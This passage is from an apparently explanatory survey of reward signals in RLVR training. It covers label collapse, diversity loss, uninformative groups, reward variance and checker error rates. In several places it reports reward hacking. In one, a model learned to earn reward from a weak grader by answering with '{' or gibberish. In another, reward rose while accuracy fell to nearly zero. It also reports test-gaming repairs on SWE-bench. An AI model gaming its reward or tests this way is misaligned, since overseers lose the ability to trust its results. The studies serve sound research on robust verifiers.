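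Adjusting the settings delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The most stable combination that He and colleagues found lasted about 1,000 steps. Runs with 32 answers per question collapsed within 180 steps, while runs with eight or fewer lasted through the whole training set, even though more votes should make each label more reliable. A KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. The starting model mattered more than these settings. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on worked reasoning, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct under the same method that made Qwen2.5-1.5B collapse.

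A checker that applies a task's rules does not become less accurate as the model grows more confident, and having a unique answer is no substitute for this advantage. He and colleagues tried an intermediate version on Countdown, in which the model judged its own expressions against the rules. The share of correct rewards dipped around step 200 and then recovered to above one half, while the true success rate kept rising. Checking a sum is easier than finding one, so the model's judgments remained more reliable than its votes. But the result covers one simple puzzle, and the smaller base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts tested.

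### What a single reference costs

A key that lists one answer when several are right does more than reject good work. It also teaches the model to stop producing the alternatives. If training maximizes reward minus a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible model gives each answer y a probability

P*(y) ∝ P_start(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here P_start is the probability before training and r(y) is the reward. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, point out that two answers with equal rewards should therefore keep their original probability ratio. Suppose a model solves the Countdown puzzle as 1 + 2 + 3 in 60% of its right answers and as 1 × 2 × 3 in the other 40%. A rule checker rewards both equally, so training should ideally leave the split at 60 to 40. If the answer key lists only 1 + 2 +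 3, the ratio of its probability to that of the other solution grows by a factor of exp(1/β). With β at 0.05, that factor is about 485 million, so the model would almost never give the second solution.

In practice, variety also shrinks when every right answer earns the same reward. Li and colleagues simulated a model with two equally good groups of answers. In 832 of 900 runs, one group fell below an average of one appearance per set of sampled answers within 1,000 steps. It rose back above that level within the next 200 steps in only 2.6% of those runs. This happens because chance gives one group a small lead, training reinforces whatever the model happened to sample, and an answer that never appears can't earn a reward. Larger sets of sampled answers generally reduced the imbalance.

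The same thing can happen to ways of reasoning when the final answer is unique. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on mathematics with ordinary GRPO. On GSM8K, the share of problems it solved in a single attempt rose from 46.9% to 52.7%, but its pass@8, the share of problems that at least one of eight attempts solves, fell from 77.6% to 75.5%. Average pass@8 over six tests, however, rose from 44.2% to 45.4%. Li and colleagues raised that average to 46.9% by storing varied correct solutions from the original model and retraining on them whenever the model became less likely to produce them.

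A single reference therefore does not explain all the variety that a model loses. Zhou and colleagues directly tested part of the harm from using a single reference by giving VeriFree several equivalent versions of each mathematics answer, and accuracy improved only slightly. A small gain is expected when the alternatives are 8/5 and 1.6, because a model can adopt the reference's notation without changing the answer's meaning.

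The risk is greater when the alternative answers differ in substance. *DARL* (2026), which aims to encourage diverse answers in training without verifiers, notes that such training methods assume a capable model will give consistent answers that it can evaluate itself. For a question such as how a town should reduce traffic, consistency is a poor sign of quality. If the reference answer proposes a bus lane, reasoning that leads to a good case for a congestion charge earns little reward, and the more successful the training is, the less often the model will suggest a congestion charge.

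## Does a clean reward make training stable?

In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 mathematics problems whose answers they had converted to whole numbers to minimize grading errors. The reward was about as clean as an RLVR reward gets, but ordinary GRPO reached only 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model. The researchers attributed the low score to the training procedure and raised it to 50% by changing that procedure.

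Researchers may call training stable because the accuracy curve is smooth, because runs with different random seeds end with similar accuracy, or because accuracy doesn't fall late in training. A model that never changes would meet all three criteria, so stability doesn't guarantee that the model learns.

### Groups that give no update

A group whose answers all score the same gives GRPO nothing to learn from, even if every score is correct. (Taken literally, the advantage formula then divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting the result to zero.) If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G answers score the same is

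p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight answers and a 5% success rate, the probability that all are wrong or all are right is 0.95⁸ + 0.05⁸, or about 66%. At a 50% success rate, it is 2 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.8%.

| Success rate | No update, 4 answers | No update, 8 answers | No update, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% or 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 20% or 80% | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |

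Groups of answers can give no update far more often than a model's average success rate suggests, because problems differ in difficulty. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Qwen3.5-9B solved individual GSM8K problems. Its average was 32.5%, so if all the problems had been equally hard, 56% of groups of two would have given no update. The actual figure was 90%, because the model never solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved another 22.5%. In one training run with four answers per group, 69% of 800 groups gave no update, mostly because every answer was wrong.

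These groups can still affect the model if the training objective includes a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this with 190 MATH problems, each of which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved in all 512 attempts or in none. Because the problems produced no advantages, the updates came mostly from the penalty, which only keeps the model close to its reference copy.

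The waste tends to grow during training. In the ByteDance runs, the share of prompts that the model answered correctly on every attempt kept rising, so fewer prompts contributed to each update and the updates became noisier. *COPO* (2025) describes how a model can eventually stop improving because it has mastered the easy problems and fails every attempt at the hard ones.

### Filtering and choosing problems

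The ByteDance researchers' remedy, dynamic sampling, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws new prompts until the batch has 512 usable ones, each with 16 answers. Adding this filter to their other changes raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. Each figure is an average of 32 passes over the test, which reduces random variation in the model's answers but not variation between training runs.

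The filter requires more sampling, as *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes. At a 5% success rate, the model must generate roughly three groups of eight answers to get a usable one. *DAPO* argues that the extra groups need not slow training much, because a few very long answers usually determine how long generation takes. In its comparison, the run with the filter reached the same accuracy sooner.

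Developers can avoid some of this waste by choosing problems of medium difficulty in advance. They have the model attempt each problem several times and keep those it solves sometimes but not always. If the true success rates are between 20% and 80%, at most 17% of groups of eight attempts give no update.

But a few attempts give only a rough estimate of how often the model solves a problem. If the true success rate is 5%, the model will still get at least one right answer in eight attempts about a third of the time. The selection also goes out of date, because the model may soon always solve a problem that it solved half the time at the start. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes GRESO, which keeps the selection current by using earlier rewards to predict which prompts will be uninformative and skipping them before the model writes any answers.

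Selecting problems of medium difficulty can also remove ones that would have taught the model something new. A problem solved once in a hundred attempts rarely produces an update, but when it does, the successful answer may use a method the model hardly ever uses. *COPO* argues against discarding even the groups whose advantages are all zero, because they still contain information about the overall direction of training.

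Nie and colleagues keep these groups but replace the group average with a fixed reference, so that a right answer always gets an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. When every answer is wrong, the model is trained against all of them. They prove that, on average, a small step of this kind raises the chance that at least one answer in a new group will be right. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 200 steps with several random seeds and measured its accuracy on GSM8K.

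| Answers per group | Reference | Runs | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Group average | 7 | 28.4% | 26.5% to 30.6% |
| 4 | Fixed | 7 | 73.8% | 64.6% to 90.1% |
| 8 | Group average | 7 | 81.7% | 80.9% to 82.2% |
| 8 | Fixed | 5 | 85.8% | 82.6% to 93.6% |

This test compares seeds directly and shows that agreement between them can be misleading. With four answers and the group average, all seven runs ended within about four points of each other because the model had hardly improved on its starting accuracy of 25.5%. Results with the fixed reference varied widely, but its worst run was 34 points better than the best run with the group average. With eight answers, the group average worked well and gave consistent results.

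Qwen3.5-9B's starting accuracy is oddly low, given that Li and colleagues' 0.5-billion-parameter model solved 46.9% of GSM8K problems before any such training. Qwen3.5-9B may have failed because its answers had the wrong format or were cut off before they finished. Penalizing every answer in a failed group could quickly correct such faults, so the gain may be much smaller when a model fails because the problems are hard. The same researchers also tried MATH-500, where the fixed reference did better, but the test was too small to be conclusive.

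### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Reward models rarely give two answers the same score, but they can cause a milder version of the same problem. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow whenever the reward varies little among the answers the model is likely to write.

A reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs it ranks in the right order. Suppose a reward model scores three condolence letters, from best to worst, at 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500. The ranking is perfect, but the scores are so close that training does little to make the language model write more letters like the best one.

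Let V be the variance of the reward over the answers that the initial model would write, averaged over the training prompts. The theorem states that the time T needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount satisfies

T ≥ C × V^(−1/3)

The constant C depends on the size of the desired gain, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the network. If V is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to progress on any reward, including the true one, no matter how accurate the reward model is.

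The proof starts from an earlier result about the softmax function, which language models use to turn internal scores into probabilities. In these models, the gradient (the direction and size of the change in the weights that would raise the reward fastest) shrinks as the variance of the reward shrinks. A small gradient could still grow quickly and speed up training, so Razin and colleagues also show that low variance makes the higher derivatives small. This keeps the gradient from growing quickly, so the weights change slowly.

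In a toy model with one adjustable number θ, the chance of a right answer is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), and a perfect verifier gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the reward. It is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and about 0.01 at 1%. If training follows this slope in very small steps, raising the success rate from 1% to 11% takes about 58 times as long as raising it from 50% to 60%. Dividing by the reward's standard deviation, as GRPO does, reduces the ratio to about 18.

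Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B on general prompts. A strong reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" reward. They trained five weaker reward models to imitate it, and these ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own answers correctly. They made a sixth by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. It had perfect accuracy, but its variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five on the same scale.

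The true reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the reward models worked better than training directly on the true reward, whose variance was 0.26. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and the negative one partly reflects the deliberate inclusion of a perfectly accurate model with low variance.

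The advantage of the less accurate models was temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall. The experiment averages each result over three runs and mainly measures how fast a model learns over six passes, so it provides little evidence about late decline in long runs.

None of this counts against answer keys, because a pass/fail check gives right answers the highest possible score and wrong answers the lowest. The variance of the reward is therefore low only if the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

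### Graded scores or pass/fail?

OpenAI recommends graded scores. A model can learn from these even when every answer in a group is wrong, but it can also learn the wrong thing. With pass/fail rewards, a group in which every answer is wrong does no harm.

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta tried to combine the two approaches in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025). In their method, HERO, a rule-based verifier sorts the answers into accepted and rejected, and a reward model ranks the answers within each set. In training on easily checked problems, HERO rescales the reward model's scores to between −0.05 and 0.05 for rejected answers and between 0.95 and 1.05 for accepted ones, so a rejected answer can never score above an accepted one.

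After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems that the verifier could easily check and, in a separate run, on 2,000 problems for which the verifier had rejected the model's answers. They tested both resulting models on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and two without. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
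|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2% on the easily checked tests and 47.1% on the others. Training with the verifier alone on hard-to-check problems therefore left it slightly worse on the easily checked tests. This is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen training problems on which the verifier rejected the model's answers, so many groups probably received no reward.

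Taking a weighted average of the verifier's and the reward model's scores did not help much. Results on the easily checked tests ranged from 55.9% to 58.7% depending on the weights, about the same as with the verifier alone. Keeping accepted answers above rejected ones seems to matter more than having graded scores. Tao and colleagues also found that grading the rejected answers helped more than grading the accepted ones, which supports the idea that failed groups contain useful information.

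But when the verifier rejects every answer, the reward model alone determines the update, and the narrow range of its scores, from −0.05 to 0.05, does not weaken it. Suppose all eight answers to the baker's problem are wrong and their scores are spread evenly over that range. Their standard deviation is about 0.033, so the standard GRPO formula gives the highest-scoring wrong answer an advantage of +1.53 and the lowest −1.53. In the original group with three right answers, each right answer had an advantage of only +1.29.

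HERO also multiplies all the rewards in a group by a factor that increases with the spread of the reward model's scores. Tao and colleagues report that this raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.2% on a test of 250 questions whose answers are hard to check. The standard GRPO formula would cancel a factor shared by the whole group, so either the training used a different formula or the gain came from something other than the weighting, possibly chance.

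These tables measure final accuracy. The most relevant evidence on late decline comes from the runs that used only the reward model. In the runs on easily checked problems, accuracy on MATH-500 rose to about 80% and stayed there. In the runs on hard-to-check problems, it fell from about 75% to nearly zero between steps 50 and 150 while the reward kept rising, which is a case of reward hacking. Graded scores seem worth adding when a verifier limits their influence, but using a learned score alone is risky if the answers are hard to check.

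### Instability with a perfect verifier

Even a perfect verifier can make a model's answers less varied. Researchers measure variety by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many outputs and low when it concentrates on a few. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, discuss an approximation for how one update changes it:

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log P(y), A(y))

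Here P(y) is the probability of answer y before the update and A(y) is its advantage. Entropy falls when more likely answers have higher advantages. If a model gets 69 for the baker's sum 80% of the time, rewarding 69 makes its answers less varied, but if it gets 69 only 20% of the time and usually makes the same mistake, rewarding 69 makes them more varied at first. So as a model improves, correct rewards increasingly reduce entropy. If the answers in a group become nearly identical, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that group.

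Clipping adds to the problem by limiting unlikely tokens more than likely ones. With the usual limit of 20%, it removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to beyond 0.012, whereas a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. The ByteDance researchers saw entropy fall quickly under ordinary GRPO. Raising the upper limit to 28% while leaving the lower one at 20% kept entropy higher and improved accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%. This evidence comes from a pair of training curves, so it can show how a run develops but not whether repeated runs agree.

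Chen and colleagues separated the effect of clipping from the quality of the reward by giving rewards at random. Random rewards are unrelated to how likely an answer was, so the approximation, which leaves out clipping, predicts no change in entropy. With clipping, entropy fell. Chen and colleagues also report that lower entropy did not by itself improve accuracy, while other researchers have linked falling entropy to better results. Because these findings conflict, entropy is a poor measure of whether training is going well, and Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on it.

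Training can also become unstable when the answers come from an older version of the model. To save time, developers often update the weights several times on the same batch of answers. The ByteDance researchers made 16 updates per batch and Tao and colleagues made four. By the last update, the model may no longer be likely to write the answers it is learning from. Clipping limits the resulting error but does not remove it.

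The software can cause a similar mismatch even before the first update. Tao and colleagues generated answers with one program, vLLM, and trained with another, verl. Such programs can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights because they round numbers differently or perform operations in a different order. None of the comparisons described here changes only the number of updates or only the software, so they can't show how much instability either one causes.

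Another possible cause of instability is the group average that GRPO subtracts from each reward. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, show that in groups that give an update, this average tends to be too high on hard problems and too low on easy ones. At a 5% success rate, a group of eight gives an update only if it contains at least one right answer, so the average reward in such groups is about 0.15. Before division by the standard deviation, a wrong answer therefore gets an advantage of about −0.15 instead of the correct −0.05.

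This matters less than it seems, because wrong answers in all-wrong groups get 0. Across all groups, a wrong answer averages −0.044 and a right answer averages 0.83 instead of 0.95, both 7/8 of their proper values. The averages shrink because each answer counts towards its own group's average. The shrinkage is the same at every difficulty, so it acts like a slightly lower learning rate. Yang and colleagues agree that the group average is unbiased when all groups count. They report better results on five mathematics benchmarks when they give hard problems more weight, but the gain may come from that emphasis rather than from correcting a bias.

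GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each answer before averaging over answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts for a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token answer. According to *DAPO*, this makes it harder to learn from good long answers and to discourage long, repetitive ones. Giving every token equal weight raised accuracy only from 41% to 42%, but *DAPO* reports that answer length then grew more steadily.

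They gained more by changing how they treated answers that reached the length limit. Normally, an answer cut off before it gives a result counts as wrong, even if its reasoning is sound. When the researchers left such answers out of the update, accuracy rose from 30% to 36% and the training curve became steadier. Gupta and Joshi report that leaving them out helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long. A verifier that never misjudges a finished answer can still give a misleading reward when an answer is cut off.

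## How often are determinate answers misgraded?

A correct answer is rewarded only if the answer key is right, the grading program finds the answer in the model's text, and the program recognizes that it matches the key. For example, if the key gives 1/2 and the model writes 0.5, the program must treat them as equal. Any of these conditions can fail, and the unit tests that replace the key in programming tasks can also be faulty.

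### Errors in the key

If the answer key mistakenly lists 1/3, even flawless comparison with the key does the same harm as a wrong majority label, because it rewards only that wrong answer.

Counting such errors is laborious because somebody has to solve the problems again. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of judgments on individual steps in mathematical solutions. It also reports annotation errors in 62% of a sample of tasks that ask for a database query. None of these figures describes the short final answers that most RLVR in mathematics uses. In a study closer to that case, also in the survey, researchers collected model answers that had been marked wrong and found that 16.4% were right, because the key was incomplete or the comparison had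 failed.

Developers can check a sample of a dataset for errors before training. For *Vero* (2026), a set of models that reason about images, Sarch, Cai and colleagues inspected about 50 examples from each candidate dataset and kept datasets with an error rate below 5%. A sample of that size reliably catches only datasets with many errors, and one with 10% errors would still pass about one time in nine. They also had a language model rewrite numerical answer keys in a standard decimal form, which would turn 1/2 into 0.5. After training, scores on recognition questions were 2.1 points higher than without this step, but scores on charts and on science and mathematics barely changed.

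### Finding the final answer

A reasoning model may write a value such as 0.5 several times before it reaches a conclusion. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) recommends extracting only the answer that comes after the reasoning. It also warns that the grading program can alter the answer key when converting it for comparison. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points.

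Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checkers by rewriting 4,990 known answers in ways that cannot change their value. A rejection therefore normally means the checker made an error, and nobody has to judge the answers by hand. When Xin put the answers in a box, as many training prompts require, one configuration of Math-Verify, a widely used checker from Hugging Face, accepted 75.1% of them. Another configuration accepted 8.0%, and a checker that compares text accepted none. Xin doesn't count these rejections as errors because some checkers expect another program to have removed the box already. But a developer who uses such a checker without that program will get a useless reward.

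### Comparing it with the key

The simplest comparison matches the model's answer to the answer key character by character, so it rejects 0.5 when the key has 1/2. A numerical comparison converts both to numbers and accepts the answer. A symbolic comparison uses algebra software and can also match x(x + 1) with x² + x. Checkers that recognize more kinds of equivalence also have to parse more notation correctly.

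Xin's rewrites included 1,725 conversions between fractions and decimals. The text-based checker, which descends from the one used for DeepSeekMath, rejected 25.4% of them, and Math-Verify, when set to read plain expressions, rejected 19.1%. In its default configuration, Math-Verify accepted one half written in LaTeX, the notation models usually use for mathematics, but rejected the same answer when it ended with a full stop.

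Overall, the four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Each percentage excludes the types of rewrite that the checker does not claim to handle, so the percentages do not all cover the same answers. Xin's detailed figures allow the excluded types to be added back.

| Checker | Accepted, claimed types only | Accepted, all 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | 95.2% | 87% |
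| Text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, default | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% |

The text comparison loses its lead once unreduced fractions and rewritten sets, which the first column excludes, are counted, because it rejects all of them. The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on half of all rewrites, so a reader who knows the program but not its settings knows little about how it grades.

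Error rates in a training run would differ from these, because Xin did not weight the rewrites by how often models produce them. For example, changes to spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default configuration's failures, but they also made up half of the rewrites. The default configuration rejected rewritten sets at about the same rate, 37%.

The three-stage checker never rejected a right answer that it could parse, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of rewrites. It also had the serious fault of accepting some wrong answers, because its numerical stage allows a relative difference of 0.01%, presumably to forgive rounding. When the key is 10,000, for example, it accepts 10,001. Xin tested it on 1,287 answers that were off by one. It rejected all of them when the key was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when the key was 10,000 or more. The overall false-positive rate of 16.0%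 does not show this dependence on the size of the key.

### How often rule checkers reject right answers

Measuring realistic error rates requires grading answers that models actually wrote. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and collected 8,000 answers from several models. They used GPT-4o to decide which answers matched the key. On a sample of 1,000 answers, its judgments agreed closely with those of two people (Cohen's kappa 0.93).

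They then ran three rule checkers on the answers from the strongest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In mathematics, precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) was at least 0.99, but recall (the share of right answers that are accepted) was lower. They repeated the test on WebInstruct-Verified, which has questions from physics, finance and other subjects.

| Checker | Recall in mathematics, average | Lowest of the four sets | Recall in general science |
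|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Verl mostly compares text, while the other two can interpret LaTeX. If the success rate is 50% and there are no false positives, a verifier with a recall of 0.86 requires about 1.3 times as many samples as a perfect one, and a verifier with a recall of 0.35 requires 4.7 times as many, according to the sample formula given earlier.

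High precision doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate. A checker with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.88 accepts about 1% of the wrong answers if half of all answers are right, but about 8% if 90% are right, because there are then far fewer wrong answers.

Recall also fell as the models improved. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard questions that only strong models can solve, because their answers tend to be complicated. In one example, the answer key gave an angle as π/4 and the model wrote 45°. A checker given only the two answers lacks the context that the question was about an angle.

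Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined the rejected answers instead. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. A rule checker called Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models regraded these, and both judged 87,000 (38.5%) to be correct. A manual check of 200 of the 87,000 found one mistake. The check did not cover the other rejected answers, some of which may also have been correct, so the true share may be higher.

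This figure is a share of the rejected responses, though the abstract of *TinyV* applies it to the model's responses in general. The false-negative rate is much lower. The model generated about a million answers. If nearly all of them were in the correct format and the accepted ones were correct, the checker rejected 87,000 of about 860,000 correct answers, or 10%. This is in line with the 7% to 14% that Huang and colleagues found in mathematics.

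The most common cause of misgrading was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as when one used an interval and the other an inequality.

Xu and colleagues also graded answers during training, on 5,000 problems they had selected for difficulty. About 20% of all answers were right but rejected. Early on, Prime Verifier accepted no answers in 50% of the groups, while the language models accepted none in only 35%. So in 15% of groups, Prime Verifier rejected every right answer, and the group produced no update.

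### Errors that come in groups

A model often writes all its answers to a question in the same form. If the answer key has 1/2 and the model writes 0.5 in all eight answers, a text comparison marks them all wrong, and the only harm is a wasted prompt. If the model writes 1/2 in four answers and 0.5 in the other four, the first four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, although all eight are right.

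Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this clustering in 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means that errors are independent and 1 means that a checker gets a group entirely right or entirely wrong. For averaging out errors, eight answers are then worth only

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

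independent ones. The correlation was 0.47 for fractions and 0.59 for symbolic expressions, but only 0.09 for stray spaces at the end of an answer.

Part of the correlation may reflect that some questions are harder to grade than others. Suppose a checker never errs on half of the questions and has an independent 50% chance of erring on each answer to the other half. The errors would still have a correlation of 0.33 across all the questions. Xin acknowledges this problem. A second problem is that Xin calculated the correlation from rule checkers' verdicts, without human labels, so it is unclear how well the correlation separates grading errors from ordinary wrong answers.

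The same study suggests that the choice of rule checker often matters little. Xin recalculated the advantages with four simple checkers, from exact matching to a numerical comparison that also handles percentages and sets. Switching checkers changed the sign of any advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. A small model's answers to ordinary problems mostly match the form used in the key, unlike the deliberately awkward rewrites in Xin's first audit.

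### Why thin tests accept wrong programs

Suppose the task is to write a function that halves a number, and the tests check that it turns 2 into 1, 4 into 2 and 10 into 5. A program that discards the remainder passes all three tests because none of them uses an odd number, but it turns 1 into 0 instead of 0.5.

An answer key gives one example of a right answer, and the checker accepts only answers it can show are equal to that example. This causes false negatives when a right answer is written in a form the checker can't match. A test suite instead checks conditions that every right program should meet. A wrong program can also meet them, so gaps in the tests cause false positives.

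The evidence from code fits this explanation. Gupta and Joshi report that increasing the number of tests in HumanEval 80-fold lowered measured pass rates by up to 28.9%. For MBPP, another set of short programming problems, they report that the original tests accept 15.3% of a base model's programs that extended tests reject. On inspection, only about half of these false positives were real errors, so the extended tests were sometimes wrong too.

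An automated attacker found incorrect repairs that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects. It had several attempts at each task, and its first attempt succeeded on 18.4%. The attacker was looking for gaps in the tests, so an ordinary model would probably submit such repairs less often, at least before training starts to reward them.

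Whether a check rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones depends on the check's design, not on whether the task is mathematics or code. When a language model wrote new tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference solution. Xin's three-stage checker made the opposite mistake, accepting 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000.

### Does a better checker give better training?

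TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues trained to recognize right answers that Prime Verifier rejects. They run it only after a rejection, which adds about 6% overhead to training. They trained two models on 5,000 problems known to cause false negatives. Using TinyV raised the average score on four tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

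Most of the gain came from one test, HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the researchers assembled because their answers are hard to check. Scores on it rose by 10.0 points for the first model and 6.4 for the second, while the average gains over the other three tests were about 0.2 and 1.6 points. But Prime Verifier graded those three tests, and it would have marked correct answers wrong when they were in formats that TinyV had allowed. The true gain on ordinary problems could therefore be somewhat larger.

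*xVerify* (2025) presents a family of small models that judge whether a long response matches a reference answer. Even the smallest, with half a billion parameters, was more accurate on fixed collections of responses than every other method tested except GPT-4o. However, Gupta and Joshi report that training with xVerify as the reward gained only 0.8 points over training with Math-Verify.

A small gain is plausible if the rule checker already does well on the training problems. Huang and colleagues measured a recall of 0.935 for Math-Verify on DeepScaleR, a popular mathematics training set, so even a perfect replacement could recover only 6.5% of the right answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model verifier mattered much more in training when the answers were harder to check.

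Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with Math-Verify alone and with three combinations in which a language model rechecked the answers Math-Verify rejected. One combination used a general model with 1.5 billion parameters, another used the same model after Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned it to check answers, and the third used general-verifier, which other researchers had trained for that purpose. The last column shows each run's best average score on six mathematics tests.

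| Checker | Precision | Recall | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 0.995 | 0.935 | 55.0% |
| With general 1.5B model | 0.986 | 0.968 | 57.3% |
| With fine-tuned 1.5B model | 0.983 | 0.973 | 55.6% |
| With general-verifier | 0.994 | 0.987 | 57.0% |

Fine-tuning improved the 1.5B model as a grader. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, averaged over four datasets. But after about 450 training steps, the reward from the combined grader that included it jumped, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell steeply. The model in training had learned to earn reward by answering with a single symbol such as "{" or a long stretch of gibberish. On another mathematics set, Skywork-OR1, the fine-tuned grader led to a worse result than Math-Verify alone, 55.5% against 58.7%.

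Gains and losses could both be larger in general science, where Math-Verify's recall was only 0.47. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Training with Math-Verify raised the score to 41.4%, and adding general-verifier raised it to 45.0%. With the fine-tuned checker, the final score was 35.9%, slightly below the starting score.

### What accuracy on fixed answers predicts

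Accuracy on fixed answers can identify a checker that is too poor to use. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the model worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. Accuracy is a much weaker guide for choosing among good checkers. The fine-tuned checker and the general one had nearly the same precision and recall on DeepScaleR, but training collapsed only with the fine-tuned one.

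A fixed collection of answers contains only those that some model already tends to write. Hardly any of them are just "{", so wrongly accepting "{" barely lowers a checker's score on such a test. But training can make "{" the model's usual answer, and then that one flaw determines nearly every reward.

Testing a checker with deliberate nonsense helps, but only partly. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of trick answer on 471 problems. The fine-tuned checker accepted 29.5% of the answers that were just an empty symbol. The general model it was based on accepted 23.6%, yet the model in training did not exploit this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect that a stronger model would have. By contrast, xVerify-3B-Ia accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of trick answer, and in a training run its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. It gives its verdict directly, without first writing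 out reasoning that a trick answer could steer. The training result is encouraging, but it comes from a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the information a training run produces is generally not enough to detect which accepted answers are wrong. Someone has to regrade a sample of the current model's answers by another method. Huang and colleagues did this with 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, which showed them that the jump in reward at step 450 did not reflect an improvement in the model.

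## How much random error can training bear?

In mathematics, rule-based checkers reject roughly 7% to 14% of correct answers, yet models still improve when trained with them. If these errors are random and depend only on whether an answer is correct, they slow training by lowering J, the share of the true reward difference that remains after grading. It is less clear whether they also lower the model's final accuracy.

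### A model of competing answers

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) study this question with a simplified model of GRPO. They group a language model's answers to a prompt into a few recurring modes. For the baker's sum, one mode multiplies and then subtracts, another adds 12 seven times before subtracting, and a third leaves out the sale and stops at 84. The modes compete for a fixed total probability, like species in models of natural selection. A mode's probability grows if its answers earn more than the average reward.

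In the simplest case there is one right mode and one wrong one. Let p be the chance of a right answer. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. This gap moves the model only if it writes both kinds of answer, which makes the expected push on its internal score for right answers p(1 − p) × J/σ. A given push also changes p most when p is near one half, which contributes another factor of p(1 − p). With a learning rate η, the result is

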